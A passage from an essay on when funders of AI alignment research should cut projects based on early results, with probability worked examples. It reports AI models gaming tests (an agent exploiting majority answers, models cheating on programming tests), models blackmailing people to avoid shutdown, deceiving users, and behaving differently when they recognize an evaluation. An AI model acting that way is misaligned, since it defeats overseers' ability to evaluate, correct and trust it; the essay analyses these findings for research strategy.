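The disadvantage is that a funder can't cut approaches she doesn't see. MIRI had kept most of its work private, so an outside reviewer could not have judged whether the theory or the execution was at fault, or whether another group should take up the work. Refusing to renew a grant also stops work slowly. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) said that it tries to hold at least two years of reserves and still did, but that it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also fund its policy work. If all of them had refused that winter, MIRI could have continued for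 about two years.

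## Whether early alignment results predict success with more capable systems

A funder who cuts alignment projects based on early results assumes that those results will hold for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Unlike the vaccine makers of 2020, alignment researchers have no final trial. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers can't safely give a highly capable AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests, and have to judge how much these matter for the system they are worried about.

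Scientists in other fields make similar judgements and correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium that carried light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because researchers might discover a mistake only after somebody has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing between research directions, as a program manager does at a gate, among the tasks that people judge badly and can't easily check.

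Early results could be a poor guide to later success for four main reasons. The model may recognize that it is being tested. The team may tune its method to the test score. Several approaches may rest on the same false assumption. Theoretical work may produce no results before the funding review.

### Models that recognize a test

Studies reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that current models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that larger models do it better. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from the AI Security Institute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment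 because the model remarked on the tests too often for the results to be reliable.

Researchers disagree about how much test awareness matters. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's mention of a test has little effect on what it does. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, reaches a similar view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His colleagues found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and they removed it. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness has a minor effect compared with the progress Anthropic's models have made. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

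If models' awareness of being tested raises every team's score equally, a funder can still rank the teams correctly. The ranking would be wrong if one approach improved its score by making the model better at spotting tests. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for training methods, guarded against this on their larger models by rejecting any method that increased test awareness. That check takes few resources, but it works only while researchers can detect the awareness.

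Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, expects models to get better at hiding misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that interpretability may hold up longer than tests of behaviour, because a more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test but may not be able to avoid thinking about pretending. If he is right, a funder should be wary of cutting interpretability just because it does worse than other approaches on today's behavioural tests.

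### Methods tuned to the score

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 had different results on whether a high score carries over to other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model performed as well as it could.

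Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The AI agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was not statistically significant.

A funder that required a score of 0.9 to continue would have kept funding this method. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea at that scale and scored it in a simple way, and that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entry. Human teams approaching a funding decision face the same temptation to raise their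 scores with shortcuts.

In the August experiment, by contrast, the gains that Chen and colleagues measured carried over to larger models, perhaps because their agents had to do well on several benchmarks at once. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments tackled different problems, but it suggests that a funder can make early results more predictive by scoring teams on several tests and keeping another one hidden.

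The larger models in August were still small by commercial standards. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive heavy training on other tasks, which developers routinely give commercial models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that training models to be more consistent reduced their cheating on tasks but made them flatter users more. Africa and Mani advise testing again after the training, especially when the size of the model changes. A funder could make that second test a condition of any scale-up.

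### Projects that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weak model to supervise a strong one add little burden for developers and fit easily into current training, but these three techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques would fail if models generalized in dangerous ways from their alignment training.

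The ratings are rough. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and for one technique they list deception as not a problem in their table but as a possible problem in their text. Still, combining techniques that share a weakness gives no more protection against it than using one of them alone, just as approaches that share a false assumption fail together in the 110-unit example.

Evidence can overlap in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a funder starts with even odds that the system is safe, and each paper alone would double those odds. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1, but if they all repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds should be only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the system is unsafe.

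If ten projects share an assumption and eight pass their gate, the funder may have learned much less than eight successes suggest. She can still compare the projects, but their results can't show whether the assumption is true. She might learn more from an experiment that tests the assumption directly than from an eleventh project that relies on it.

### Work that shows results late

It can take years to learn whether a theorem is useful, and some experimental work is slow too. Leike writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to get AI to do well at difficult tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. He thinks the central unsolved problem is overseeing work that people can't evaluate. A manager who decided after one year whether to keep funding a project might have cut the research most relevant to that problem.

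A lack of results is stronger evidence against a project when a good project would probably have produced some by then. Suppose a theoretical program has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound one has a 5 per cent chance each year of producing something that others can recognize as progress. After three years without recognizable progress, the chance that the program is sound falls only to 8.7 per cent. If a sound program had an 80 per cent chance of showing progress within three years, the chance would instead fall to 2.2 per cent.

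Patience can also be a mistake, as it was for the physicists who believed in the aether. Before a project starts, a funder can ask the team how likely it would be to show results by the gate if its approach were sound, and record the answer. If the team says "very likely" and then has nothing to show, the funder has a reason to cut the project. If the team says "hardly at all", the gate won't help the funder judge the project, and she can decide at the start whether to fund it for the whole term.

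### Learning from each generation of models

The best reply to these doubts is that researchers can test what they learned from one generation of models on the next. Leike was worried in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. In Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than the models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 behaved better still.

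Simple additions to the training data reduced one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to almost nothing in Sonnet 4.5. Leike reported in January 2026 that the failures had not returned. They had appeared early, in models too weak to do much damage, and the fixes carried over to the next model.

Leike works for Anthropic, whose models he praises, and he calls the audits very imperfect. The audits also missed the misalignment behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, so they seem to be a fair guide only to the kinds of failure researchers have already seen. Leike also says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what the models produce.

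*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the argument to much more capable systems. It argues that if each generation of AI helps align one only slightly more capable, nobody has to align a system vastly smarter than its overseers.

A funder can work out roughly how far a good record should reassure her. Suppose alignment methods have carried over in each of the last four moves to a more capable generation, and she began with no idea how often they do, so that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely. The chance that they will carry over in all of the next m moves is then

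5 / (5 + m).

The estimated chance of continued success is 83 per cent for the next generation of models, 50 per cent for the next five generations and 20 per cent for the next twenty. A good record is therefore much stronger evidence that a method will work on next year's models than that it will work on distant ones.

The formula also assumes that each move resembles the previous ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. A comment quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between failures people can learn from and a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Even if progress towards that situation is gradual, methods still need to work once it arrives. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that a developer could align an almost dangerous system and still have only one try at aligning the first dangerous one.

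This is a good argument against certainty, but it is less useful for choosing between approaches. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could falsify. If early results are no evidence about the final step, they also give a funder no reason to prefer one approach to another, and she has to rely on cost, variety and her own judgement.

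Hubinger is between the two camps. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned AI. He put the chance of catastrophe from models becoming misaligned simply by learning to predict text at 5 to 10 per cent, but has since lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent because models have grown a great deal without this happening. He gave the highest chance, 20 to 25 per cent, to catastrophe from developers training AI to pursue long-term goals, such as running a company, and so teaching it to seek power. He says researchers have barely encountered this problem yet because developers haven't done much training of that kind. The evidence has therefore hardly changed his estimate for this danger.

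Hubinger proposes deliberately creating the problem in a model that researchers can study. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. Hubinger expects the best evidence for a future training method to come from first trying it on these models, where researchers know the right answer.

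In the AuditBench tests, the success rate depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaw. A funder can reject a tool that finds none of the planted flaws, but ranking tools by small differences in how many they find would be rash.

### The budget of 110 with a weaker test

The funder with 110 units had a 41 per cent chance of at least one success if she funded five approaches to the end. Her chance rose to 62 per cent if she seeded fifteen and scaled up four, using a test that passed 80 per cent of working approaches and 30 per cent of failing ones.

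Alignment tests may be much weaker than that. Suppose half of the approaches that would eventually work are quick, and 70 per cent of these pass. The other half are slow, and only 30 per cent pass. Overall, 50 per cent of working approaches pass. Suppose 40 per cent of failing approaches pass too, because their teams tune them to the score. The chance that an approach which passes will work is then

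0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 12.2 per cent.

That is only slightly better than the 10 per cent she started with. Four such approaches give her a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as she would have had without a gate. If only 10 per cent of the slow approaches pass, and teams get half of the failing approaches through, the test lowers her chance of success.

| Working approaches that pass | Failing approaches that pass | Chance that a passer works | Chance that at least one of the four works |
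|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 23% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 40% | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 30% | 80% | 4% | 15% |

As before, pruning helps only if working approaches pass more than about 1.27 times as often as failing ones. This threshold is close to 5/4 because paying for the seed projects leaves the funder with four scale-ups instead of five. It hardly changes if each approach has a 2 per cent chance of working instead of 10 per cent.

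She won't know which row of the table describes her test. Suppose she thinks it is either the test in the top row or one that passes 40 per cent of working approaches and 50 per cent of failing ones. She should then prune only if she thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that it is the top-row test. If the other test might be as misleading as the one in the bottom row, the threshold rises to 55 per cent.

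For training methods aimed at known failures, a funder can reasonably trust early results, at least for the next generation or two of models. Several benchmarks, a hidden test and a trial on a larger model should together separate good methods from bad ones well enough. She has little reason to trust early results for failures that may appear only in far more capable systems, so there she would probably do better to fund a few different approaches to the end than to rank fifteen.

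### Cutting on a weak signal

A funder with a doubtful test can still make cuts if she relies on the comparisons she trusts most. The simplest rule is to cut between teams that share an approach and avoid cutting between approaches. Suppose a quarter of approaches are sound, 40 per cent of teams are competent, and a competent team succeeds if its approach is sound, so that a team picked at random again has a 10 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that the gate can identify competent teams but not sound approaches. If the funder spreads her fifteen seed projects over four approaches and scales up one competent team in each approach that has one, she has a 61 per cent chance of at least one success.

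This limits her to four approaches. If she could judge competence equally well in teams doing completely different work, she could seed fifteen approaches and succeed 67 per cent of the time. Convergent's focused research organizations do something similar when one team tries several methods of reaching the same goal and drops the weaker ones. DARPA's quantum initiative has so far kept a company in each of six families of hardware, though this is not a rule, and DARPA judges each company against that company's own plan.

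She can also keep a minimum stake in every approach she drops, perhaps one researcher's salary. With the test that passes 50 per cent of working approaches and 40 per cent of failing ones, the eleven she drops include, on average, one that would have worked. Keeping all eleven going at one unit each would cost 11 units, so she could scale up only three approaches. Her immediate chance of success would fall from 40 to 32 per cent, in return for the chance to revive an approach later. That is a large reduction to accept for keeping all eleven, and it would be more reasonable to keep only two or three that she expects to be slow. DeepMind's interpretability team did something similar when it moved its researchers off sparse autoencoders but kept the method as a tool.

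A funder who spreads money over different assumptions will sometimes fund a less promising project. Suppose the funder backs three approaches that all depend on one assumption with an even chance of being true, and each works 20 per cent of the time if it is. A fourth approach of the same kind adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. An approach that doesn't need the assumption adds as much even if it has only a 7 per cent chance of working, compared with 10 per cent for the fourth. Dung and Mai likewise say researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over ones that fail less often. Operation Warp Speed spread its money in this way across vaccine platforms.

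Anthropic's two experiments gave conflicting results on whether variety also speeds up research. In April, agents that began from different ideas made much more progress than agents that all began from the same place. In August, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help. The main argument for variety is therefore that it protects against a shared mistake.

Writing the stopping criteria in advance protects a funder from explaining away a bad result and the team from a manager who changes her mind. DARPA does this with its go/no-go milestones. Chen and colleagues similarly required their agents to write up each method before seeing its score and did not let them edit the text afterwards. The drawbacks are that teams will work towards the criterion and that it can be wrong, as DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders may have been. A funder can reduce the risk of a wrong criterion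 by having a few people outside the team check it before the work starts.

Some reasons to stop funding an approach don't depend on predicting whether it will work. It may cost too much. Two approaches that cost 20 units each and have a 10 per cent chance of success give a funder a 19 per cent chance of at least one success, so a single approach that costs 40 needs a 19 per cent chance to be as good a use of the money. Somebody else may also be about to do the work, which is why ARIA dropped its £18 million award. These reasons are often clearer than test scores, but they also rest on forecasts. MIRI ended its theoretical work because its leaders expected advanced AI soon, and ARIA gave up a trial of its gatekeeper idea that AI companies have no particular reason to run. A funder who always cuts for cost will also tend to drop the techniques that Dung and Mai think fail in the fewest conditions,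 since those would be the most expensive for developers to adopt.

Finally, a funder can pay to make dropped work easy to restart. Giving each of the eleven dropped teams a tenth of its seed grant to publish its code, data and reasons for stopping would cost about 2 units, the price of one seed project. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve for problems that haven't yet become serious. For example, if future models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a method that trains them not to resist. ARIA makes restarting easier by continuing to pay PhD students after it ends their project. Records preserve ideas better than skills, but without them a new team would have to start again. Anyone who wanted to revive the research that MIRI kept private until it gave up on it would have this problem.
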